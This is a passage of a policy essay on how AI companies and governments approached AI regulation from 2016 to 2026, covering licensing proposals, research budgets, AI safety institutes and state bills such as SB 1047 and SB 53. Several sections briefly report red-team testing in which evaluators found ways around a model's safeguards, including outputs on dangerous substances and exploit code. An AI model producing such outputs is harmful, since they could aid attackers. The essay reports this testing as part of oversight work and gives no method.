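| X, Google's sister company | No early, prescriptive rules; more expertise in existing agencies | Studies of AI in particular industries |
| Microsoft | Shared principles, worked out with government and others | Public and private funding for work on safety, bias and accountability |
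| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Existing rules first, then voluntary best practices | Continued federal budgets for basic research |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a government consultancy | National ethical principles; no complex regulatory system | Federal research guidelines and an ethics roadmap |

None of the five asked for a new regulator or for licences. Booz Allen came closest, suggesting "approval mechanisms for AI research" modelled on the review of experiments on human subjects. Read literally, this is prior approval, though the firm offered it as one possible step in an ethics plan. Microsoft mentioned phased testing and reporting of AI in safety-critical uses, "akin to FDA clinical trials". It listed the idea among topics needing more research, which created no obligation, though a legislator could have made it a rule.

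These companies had not softened their position, because they had not asked for anything stronger before. Thierer and Castillo (2016), of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking first. Advocates of AI safety also asked mainly for research. The Future of Life Institute wanted at least 5 per cent of AI funding to go to making systems safe, robust and understandable, and its only clear request for binding limits concerned autonomous weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI, sent a list of technical problems.

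That October the White House published its conclusions in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reported a "general consensus" among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice was inadvisable at the time. This fairly summarises what the organised respondents wrote, but it fits less well with the comments from the truck driver or the person who wanted Congress to put AI into the public domain. In any case, a 25-day consultation is a poor measure of public opinion.

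The council preferred to adapt existing rules. The aviation agency would keep loosening its restrictions on drones as evidence of their safety grew, and the road-safety agency would do something similar for automated cars. This plan is sensible for cars and aircraft, because an agency already has power over them, but no agency had such power over a general-purpose AI system in a laboratory. The council's leaders believed this gap could be dealt with later, because they thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years.

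Two of the council's recommendations resemble the first of Altman's five points, on keeping regulators informed about powerful AI. The council recommended that a government committee monitor progress in AI, and that industry "work with government" to keep it informed, including about milestones that might be reached soon. Altman's version scores 3 and the council's scores 2. But the idea is obvious, and there is no sign that the officials started from his text and weakened it.

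The council was much more definite about research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015 and expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016. At the White House's workshops, business leaders, technologists and economists had called for more spending. The president's chief economist, Jason Furman, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The council recommended that the government give priority to basic and long-term AI research, where companies were unlikely to invest because rivals would share the benefits.

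Most of this was an argument for development research. At the Future of Life Institute's figure of 5 per cent, safety would have received about $55 million of the 2015 total. The council set no percentage. It issued the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* with the report, and the plan listed seven strategies without giving any of them a budget. Two were mainly about risk, one covering the ethical, legal and social effects of AI and the other covering safety and security. The rest covered long-term investment, collaboration between people and machines, shared data, standards and training.

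MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the outcome "very promising" because the White House had acknowledged the debate about long-term risk and recommended research on it. Official recognition was a gain for AI safety research, which had recently depended on private donors. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) was more sardonic, observing that the administration had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and that "more research is needed" was a key phrase.

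The Trump administration updated the previous administration's plan in June 2019. It kept most of the plan and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between government and business, according to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a summary among government records released to the privacy group EPIC.

### From $1 billion to $32 billion

Congress put the research programme into law with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act was part of that year's defence bill, which took effect in January 2021 after Congress overrode Trump's veto. It authorised about $6.3 billion over five years, three quarters of it for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science outside medicine. It also set up a White House office to coordinate AI research across government. The office was a little like the commission Calo had proposed, but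 it sat inside one of the existing bodies he had considered second best.

The Act required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. The Act therefore reaches step 2 on the five-step scale, with most of the money at step 1. It did not require any agency to decide after the research whether to regulate.

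Congress had stronger, binding proposals before it in the same years that it built up the research budget. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) includes the Algorithmic Accountability Acts of 2019 and 2022 among the texts that have shaped legal definitions of AI. These bills would have required large companies to assess the effects of automated decisions on consumers, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, but neither passed.

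An authorisation lets Congress spend up to a certain amount, but a separate appropriation provides the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorised more than $15 billion for the NSF for 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion.

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, recommended doubling non-defence spending on AI research and development every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The $32 billion figure came to dominate the debate. The commission's main concern was keeping the United States ahead of China, so it intended the money chiefly for development research, though it also wanted work on testing AI and making it reliable.

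Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired the commission. Its other members included the head of Oracle, senior figures from Microsoft and Google's cloud business, and Andy Jassy, who was about to take over Amazon. Several of these companies sold the computing that a larger AI research budget would buy. They also had the expertise that Congress wanted on a commission about AI, so their presence doesn't show whether self-interest explains the number.

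### Licensing reaches the Senate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, where Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three reforms. Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities.

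The written testimony he had submitted to the committee was weaker. In it, he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold, with incentives for companies to comply. He did not mention a new agency. Government, companies and outside experts would develop safety standards together. In his opening statement at the hearing, he referred instead to licensing and testing requirements.

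| | Written testimony | Answer to Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who would oversee developers | Not specified | A new agency |
| Entry requirement | Licensing or registration | A licence that the agency could revoke |
| Outside checks | External testing and validation | Compulsory independent audits |

Registering a model only discloses its existence to the government (step 3), whereas a company that needs a licence has to wait for an answer (step 5). Because Altman's written text says "or", Congress could have granted everything in it through registration, without giving anyone the power to stop a release. He prepared that text before the hearing and made a stronger request on the day. Perhaps Kennedy's demand for plain English led him to drop the lawyers' qualifications, or perhaps he was bolder in person.

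Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who were qualified. Although Kennedy had raised the idea, an AI executive offering to help choose his industry's regulator illustrates the concern about regulatory capture. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside Altman, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, so the industry was as divided as broadcasters had been in 1927.

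Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published its own licensing plan. Developers of the most capable models would need a licence from a new agency and would have to run those models in licensed data centres with strong security. Seven years earlier the company had asked the White House for principles and research funding, so its request had strengthened from step 1 or 2 to step 5. Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit could explain the change, since Microsoft owned many data centres and could afford to license them. But the models had also become far more capable since 2016, which is a good reason to change position.

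Other companies changed their positions less. The White House sought comments again in May 2023 and received 491. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Google and IBM were pressing the federal government to take a more active role in promoting AI.

Some critics questioned whether licensing was practical, rather than objecting that it would lead to capture or lost profits. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues studied the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They warned that computer scientists were proposing measures that might be illegal, that lawyers were proposing measures that might be technically impossible, and that there was little agreement even on which harms to address. A licensing agency needs to know what makes a model safe, as Scherer's certifying agency would have. Registration requires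 much less knowledge, so this criticism applies more strongly to Altman's answer to Kennedy than to his written text.

In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, turned the idea into a one-page framework for a law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and conflict-of-interest rules would cover its staff.

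The framework went further than Altman had in some respects. It named an existing OpenAI model as an example, so licensing would have applied to models that already existed. People harmed by AI could have sued the companies, which could not have claimed the legal immunity that websites have for their users' posts. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed the general approach at a hearing a few days later. The two senators did not turn their one-page framework into a licensing bill in that Congress.

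A less demanding bill, S. 3312, got further. It combined standards research with transparency reports for high-impact AI systems and certification for the most critical ones. The Senate's commerce committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

The only binding federal rule for frontier models in these years was President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government when they were training models above a very high computing threshold and to share their safety test results. This was mandatory disclosure, at step 3, and its legal basis was a 1950 law on defence production. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. By that May, Altman had changed his position and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

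### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had started a separate process with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held nine private AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, with more than 150 participants. The first, on 13 September, brought Altman, Musk, Schmidt, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM to the Capitol. Union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers also attended, and more than 60 senators came to listen.

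Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and afterwards reported that every one of them had raised a hand. Musk told reporters that the industry needed a referee. The guests had agreed only that government should do something, which few of them had ever denied in public, but newspapers treated this as a remarkable consensus. A guest could have raised a hand for licensing, for a disclosure law or for a single rule against faked election videos.

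In May 2024 the four senators published their conclusions as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, generally known as the roadmap. They adopted the security commission's figure and urged Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. The government was then spending roughly $3 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. The senators suggested an emergency appropriation to close the gap.

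They did not divide the $32 billion, so nobody can calculate how much was for risk research. Their list of priorities gives some idea of the balance between development and risk research. It included research across the energy and commerce departments, the NSF and NASA; the unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act; computing for university researchers; and prizes for solving large problems. Most of that was development research. The clearest items of risk research were NIST's work on testing AI, including the new US AI Safety Institute, and studies of how to make AI transparent, explainable and secure. Some items were not research, such as help for election officials and better technology for the office that enforces export controls.

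The Future of Life Institute's 5 per cent for safety would have been $1.6 billion a year of this sum. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute for 2024.

For regulation, the senators gave the committees a long list of things to consider:

- a national privacy law
- whether existing laws left gaps in dealing with AI, and how to fill them
- whether developers, businesses or users should be liable for harm
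- transparency and testing for high-risk uses
- when to require tests of a model before its release
- the risks of publishing a model for anyone to download
- faked intimate images and sexual images of children
- a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour

Blumenthal and Hawley would have made testing before release a condition of a licence. The roadmap asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when such tests would be warranted as a requirement, and it did not recommend licensing or a new agency. This is softening under the definition used here, because the Senate's main AI process turned a request that Altman, Microsoft and two senators had made in 2023 into a question for further study.

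### Who wanted the money

Critics of the roadmap blamed the guest list for the forums that preceded it. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, had objected when the forums began that technology executives were briefing senators behind closed doors instead of facing hard questions in public. Hawley stayed away from the first forum for similar reasons. When the roadmap came out, the campaign group Fight for the Future said it read as though Altman and industry lobbyists had written it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, joined other organisations in a shadow report that called for enforceable rules. AI Now's leaders complained that months of meetings had produced a list of proposals instead of a law.

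The history of the $32 billion supports part of this case. The number came from a commission chaired by a former head of Google, who later took part in the first forum. People from industry thus helped to write the roadmap's most prominent recommendation. But they did so in 2021, two years before licensing was a serious prospect in the Senate, so they can't have devised the sum as a substitute for licensing.

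Unequal access is well documented, but there is much less evidence that companies got licensing removed from the roadmap or that it was traded for research money. Some of the best-connected guests, including Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, led companies that had publicly asked for licensing. They may have argued differently in private, or not pressed the point. The forums were closed, and no marked-up draft of the roadmap shows a deleted licensing section.

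Schumer told the *New York Times* that regulation was hard because AI was changing too quickly, and that the senators had not wanted to rush. They presented the roadmap as a list of areas on which the two parties might agree. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and many Republicans distrusted any new agency. On this account, the senators put funding first because it could win enough votes from both parties to pass.

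Congress never enacted the emergency appropriation. It had already cut the NSF's budget by about 8 per cent in March 2024, to roughly $9.1 billion, and a stopgap law kept it there for 2025. For 2026, Congress gave the NSF about $8.75 billion for all of science, while the security commission had wanted $32 billion that year for AI alone. Congress did pass a binding rule from the committees' list. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The Senate approved it unanimously, and only two members of the House voted against it.

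## AI safety institutes: public bodies that test models but cannot block them

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, six months before the Senate roadmap. Britain announced its own institute the same week, during a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. These institutes do part of what Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing body would have done. Their staff test advanced models, often before release, and report what they find. They can't block a release, because developers don't need their permission to release a model.

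### How an institute tests a model

The company decides whether an institute can test its model. No British or US federal law obliges a developer to provide access, so companies do so under signed agreements, often some weeks before launch. Government evaluators measure what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. They also attack its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with such requests. Researchers call a trick that gets past them a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total on such attacks before the company released its model Fable 5 in June 2026.

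Countries differ in who else sees the results. The British institute publishes findings, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also shares its research with allied governments, according to a ministerial statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). The American body has stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

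If the results are bad, the evaluators can tell the company and suggest a fix, but the company can release the model anyway. The government can still warn others. After the British institute tested Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, officials worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on defending themselves. Early access was useful here even though the government had no power over the developer.

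All this is voluntary, at step 2 on the five-step scale, and remained so after Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026. The order set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities and asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable ones before their first release to selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that the White House had completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according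 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The American institute

The Biden administration put its institute inside NIST, whose staff develop measurements and technical standards and have almost no power to enforce them. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That October both companies were among more than 60 organisations that urged Congress to write the institute into law. This request scores 2, because the organisations asked for a permanent testing body but did not ask Congress to give it power over releases.

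Congress didn't pass the law, so the next administration was free to reshape the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute had never regulated anyone, and under its new name it kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber and biological risks. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that adopts Trump's preferred term for AI.

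| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The science and technology department |
| Early funding | Up to $10 million for 2024 | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute |
| Annual budget in 2026 | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Technical staff in 2025 | About a dozen | More than 100 |
| Founding statute | None | None |
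| Power to block a release | None | None |

The American centre's budget has stayed the same since 2024, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. It is part of the $55 million for NIST's AI work that members of the House cited in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) when they asked for full funding. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

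Obernolte's own bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured more money but worried about harming the bill's chances (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). A Senate bill would also establish the centre in law and leave most of its work voluntary, according to an unofficial summary, congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The centre's budget has not grown, even though both parties and the leading companies support it and it would threaten nobody's product, so political agreement on research and voluntary testing evidently doesn't guarantee that Congress will pay for them.

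The centre also has no statute to protect it. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Some critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now tone down its findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it money.

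### The British bill that has not arrived

Britain's institute has had more money and more stability, but the law that was supposed to accompany it has not appeared. Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning, it repeated the promise more loosely in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. According to Radmore's summary in *Government responds on governance of AI*, the new government then told a Commons committee that it would shortly consult on a law for those companies and would put the institute on a statutory footing. This would have secured the institute's existence, but would not necessarily have given it the power to block models.

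In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. That June ministers delayed the bill by at least a year, saying they wanted a broader one that also covered copyright. A month later an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee "most AI systems" at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her reply did not answer the question, and it left the same gap as the White House's 2016 plan, because existing regulators had no authority over how the companies that made the 2024 promise built their models.

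Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026. Speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties that would increase with the risk. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The government's reply to the committee on 20 November again emphasised existing regulators, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

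On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the institute had just sent him a warning. On the current course, its letter said, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute remained highly uncertain. The transcript, which the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), sets out Burnham's four principles:

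- people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories
- AI should serve good purposes

If Parliament enacted the second principle, disclosure would become mandatory (step 3), and the first and third could support a rule at step 4. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation, and when asked about a bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. The government has set no date for a bill.

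This postpones the 2024 promise without withdrawing it, just as Altman held back his regulation letter in 2015. But it makes British law depend partly on other governments, and one of the most important has already objected. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Trump said at the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, a few hours before Burnham called there for a single set of global standards.

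Little evidence suggests that AI companies caused the latest delay. Burnham told the MPs that some people in the leading laboratories had said "intervention is needed". He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the weekend before. Those conversations were private, and "intervention" could mean a domestic licensing law or a communiqué. Nobody has produced a document in which a company asks Burnham to put the treaty before the bill.

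### Whether a finding has ever changed a release

The institutes' findings have changed products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates websites for the user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The product was already on sale. There is no clear public case of an institute's finding delaying a launch, although a company could delay one without saying so publicly.

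A British case, if the account is right, shows the opposite. One member said in the Lords debate of June 2026 that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay or block such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but did not address the alleged findings, and said that sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks.

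Anthropic had written four days earlier that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers could still have found narrower flaws, or flaws in the safeguards on chemistry. Anthropic may have fixed what the institute found or judged it minor. Without the test report, outsiders can't tell whether the release was reckless.

The US government did stop the same two models three days after their release, but it acted on a company's finding and used export controls to do so. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites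 an official who confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the American centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the centre's evidence favoured the release and may have helped to end the ban. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted, so Anthropic's account is the main one available.

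Anthropic complained that older public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It also repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The episode supports that argument whether or not the ban was justified, because the government could remove a model from the market but had no published test for deciding when to do so.

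### A first stage of regulation, or a reason to wait

Supporters can argue that the institutes are a first stage of regulation, because a licensing agency would need people who know how to test a model. Much of the evidence supports this argument. Britain has built up a staff that the companies trust with unreleased models. A minister told the UK Parliament that the institute deepens existing regulators' understanding of models before deployment and often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Burnham's November statement drew on the institute's advice. In the United States, the centre's researchers were available to check Anthropic's repair within days, which would have been hard to arrange in 2022.

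The institutes' skill hasn't yet led to a duty on any developer. Neither institute's founders set a date by which the government had to decide whether to regulate, so the testing can go on indefinitely. The lack of a statute also matters for accountability. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the British institute, and the committee says it waited almost two months for confirmation. The American centre has lost staff and independence, and Trump's June order gives the NSA the central decisions about hacking risks. If Congress created a regulator now, the new body might have to rebuild some of the expertise that the centre was supposed to accumulate.

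The other possibility is that the institutes let governments and firms defer rules. This explanation is only partly convincing for Britain. When ministers turned down requests for new powers, they usually pointed to sector regulators. They also had other reasons to hesitate, including a wish to stay close to the Trump administration, and might well have delayed the bill even without the institute. However, a company has explicitly cited cooperation with the American centre as a reason to relax a state law.

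In August 2025, while California was debating a disclosure bill for frontier developers, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. He recommended that the state treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had signed either the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a relevant US agency, such as the centre. OpenAI already had an agreement with the centre and had announced that it would sign the code. The code rests on a binding law, though California can't enforce that law. The American agreement was voluntary, so Lehane's proposal would have let an arrangement at step 2 satisfy a legal duty at step 3, even though OpenAI could leave the arrangement at any time.

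In his letter, Lehane anticipated the charge that this was a way to escape regulation. He argued that duplicate and inconsistent rules would slow innovation, burden smaller developers and help Chinese competitors, who would probably ignore state law. He also argued that federal evaluators could run tests that no state could, because they had access to sensitive information and national security expertise. That last point is strong about testing, but California mainly wanted companies to publish their safety policies and follow them, and Californians cannot learn from a confidential test in Washington whether a company has done so.

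OpenAI has since asked federal policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that it does want federal testing to work, though it would also want that if it hoped to make state rules look unnecessary. Anthropic has cooperated with the same centre since 2024 but draws a different conclusion. After the Fable 5 ban, it promised the government earlier access, staff and computing power for tests, and proposed a voluntary standard for the industry. It wrote that the resulting rules "should be codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to every frontier developer.

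## What AI companies asked for once bills were on the table, 2024 to 2026

The disclosure bill that Lehane wanted to relax was California's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024, and it was much stricter. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules, so the bill scores 4 on the five-step scale.

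The bill also included a plan to support research through CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics, start-ups and community groups that could not afford the machines large companies use.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on SB 1047

OpenAI opposed the bill, fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should handle frontier safety, and that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had endorsed three Senate bills. One would have written the AI Safety Institute into law, another would have given university researchers access to computing, and the third would have paid for scholarships. None of them went above step 2. OpenAI therefore opposed a binding state rule while supporting research and voluntary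 testing in Congress, though nothing shows that it offered this support in exchange for avoiding the state rule.

Two former OpenAI employees answered the company publicly in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The main difference was that the bill would have required the company to show the public that it was keeping its promises. They argued that Congress could override the state later. The bill also applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company would have gained nothing by moving away. They quoted Altman's earlier promise that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation".

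There is some case for leaving regulation to Washington, since a model released in California is available nationwide the same day. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial*, which is otherwise harsh on OpenAI, acknowledges that the company may have objected mainly to a state doing the regulating. But only three months earlier, the Senate roadmap had left the question of licensing to committees. Without SB 1047, frontier developers faced voluntary tests and Biden's reporting order.

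Anthropic instead negotiated, asking legislators in July 2024 to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the attorney general from penalising a company before its model had caused any harm. Legislators removed the agency and largely accepted the second request, but kept penalties for imminent threats to public safety. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener's office credited Anthropic with some of the amendments, so the evidence that a company weakened a bill is stronger here than in most of this history. But others had asked for similar changes, and the bill stayed at step 4.

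Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Musk, who by then owned xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could prove just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics to study the problem and recommend safeguards. California, too, had chosen research instead of a rule, but only for a year. The group's report in June 2025 favoured transparency. Wiener used its advice in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September.

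### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required; disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
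| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | A consortium to design it | A consortium to design it |

Wiener had kept the disclosure requirements and dropped most of the rest, which moved the legislation from step 4 to step 3. A company that finds an alarming risk in its model can still release the model if it follows its safety plan and publishes what the law requires. The maximum penalty for a model that cost $100 million in computing fell from $10 million to $1 million.

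SB 53 kept CalCompute but did not fund it, and the consortium starts work only if the legislature provides the money. California's disclosure duties took effect in January 2026 and do not depend on the cluster being built. Congress had done the reverse, authorising billions for research and leaving the rules for later.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had proposed the exemption described in the previous section, and during the debate it subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a non-profit campaigning for the bill. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes a sheriff delivering the subpoena to his home. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was directing or influencing its critics. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit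 with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened in much the same way, though late. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after sponsors accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53, with a maximum fine of $3 million. Hochul might have demanded the same changes without any lobbying if she wanted New York and California to have one standard, and she kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

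### Lobbying over the European AI Act

The European Union had been drafting its AI Act since 2021. In 2022 OpenAI told officials that GPT-3, then its main model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. This is a reasonable view of a general tool, and IBM argued for something similar in the Senate. But it is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 request to license models according to their capabilities, whatever their use. Eight days after that request, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

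Some of the strongest pressure came from European governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had young AI companies to protect, proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act was stricter, requiring makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that do not comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. The lobbying delayed and narrowed the European rules, but it did not turn them into a research programme.

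### OpenAI's requests in 2025

In March 2025, responding to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for preemption of state laws on frontier models. It counted 781 state AI bills that year and warned about competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's proposal scores 2.

Altman repeated the theme on 8 May before the Senate Commerce Committee. He asked for a single, light federal framework and called approval before release disastrous. When he testified to the Senate in 2023, his first recommendation had been a licensing agency.

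But his audience had changed as well. Blumenthal, who chaired the earlier hearing, was looking for a way to regulate, whereas Ted Cruz, who chaired the later one, wanted to stop regulation from slowing American companies. Altman may have changed his mind or told each chairman roughly what that chairman wanted to hear. Either way, OpenAI's request had fallen from step 5 to step 2.

That autumn the company asked for money for infrastructure, not research. In a letter to the White House dated 27 October, it sought grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees for data centres and the electricity grid, according to The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Denies Federal Guarantees Letter Shows OpenAI Requested*. It also asked the government to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres.

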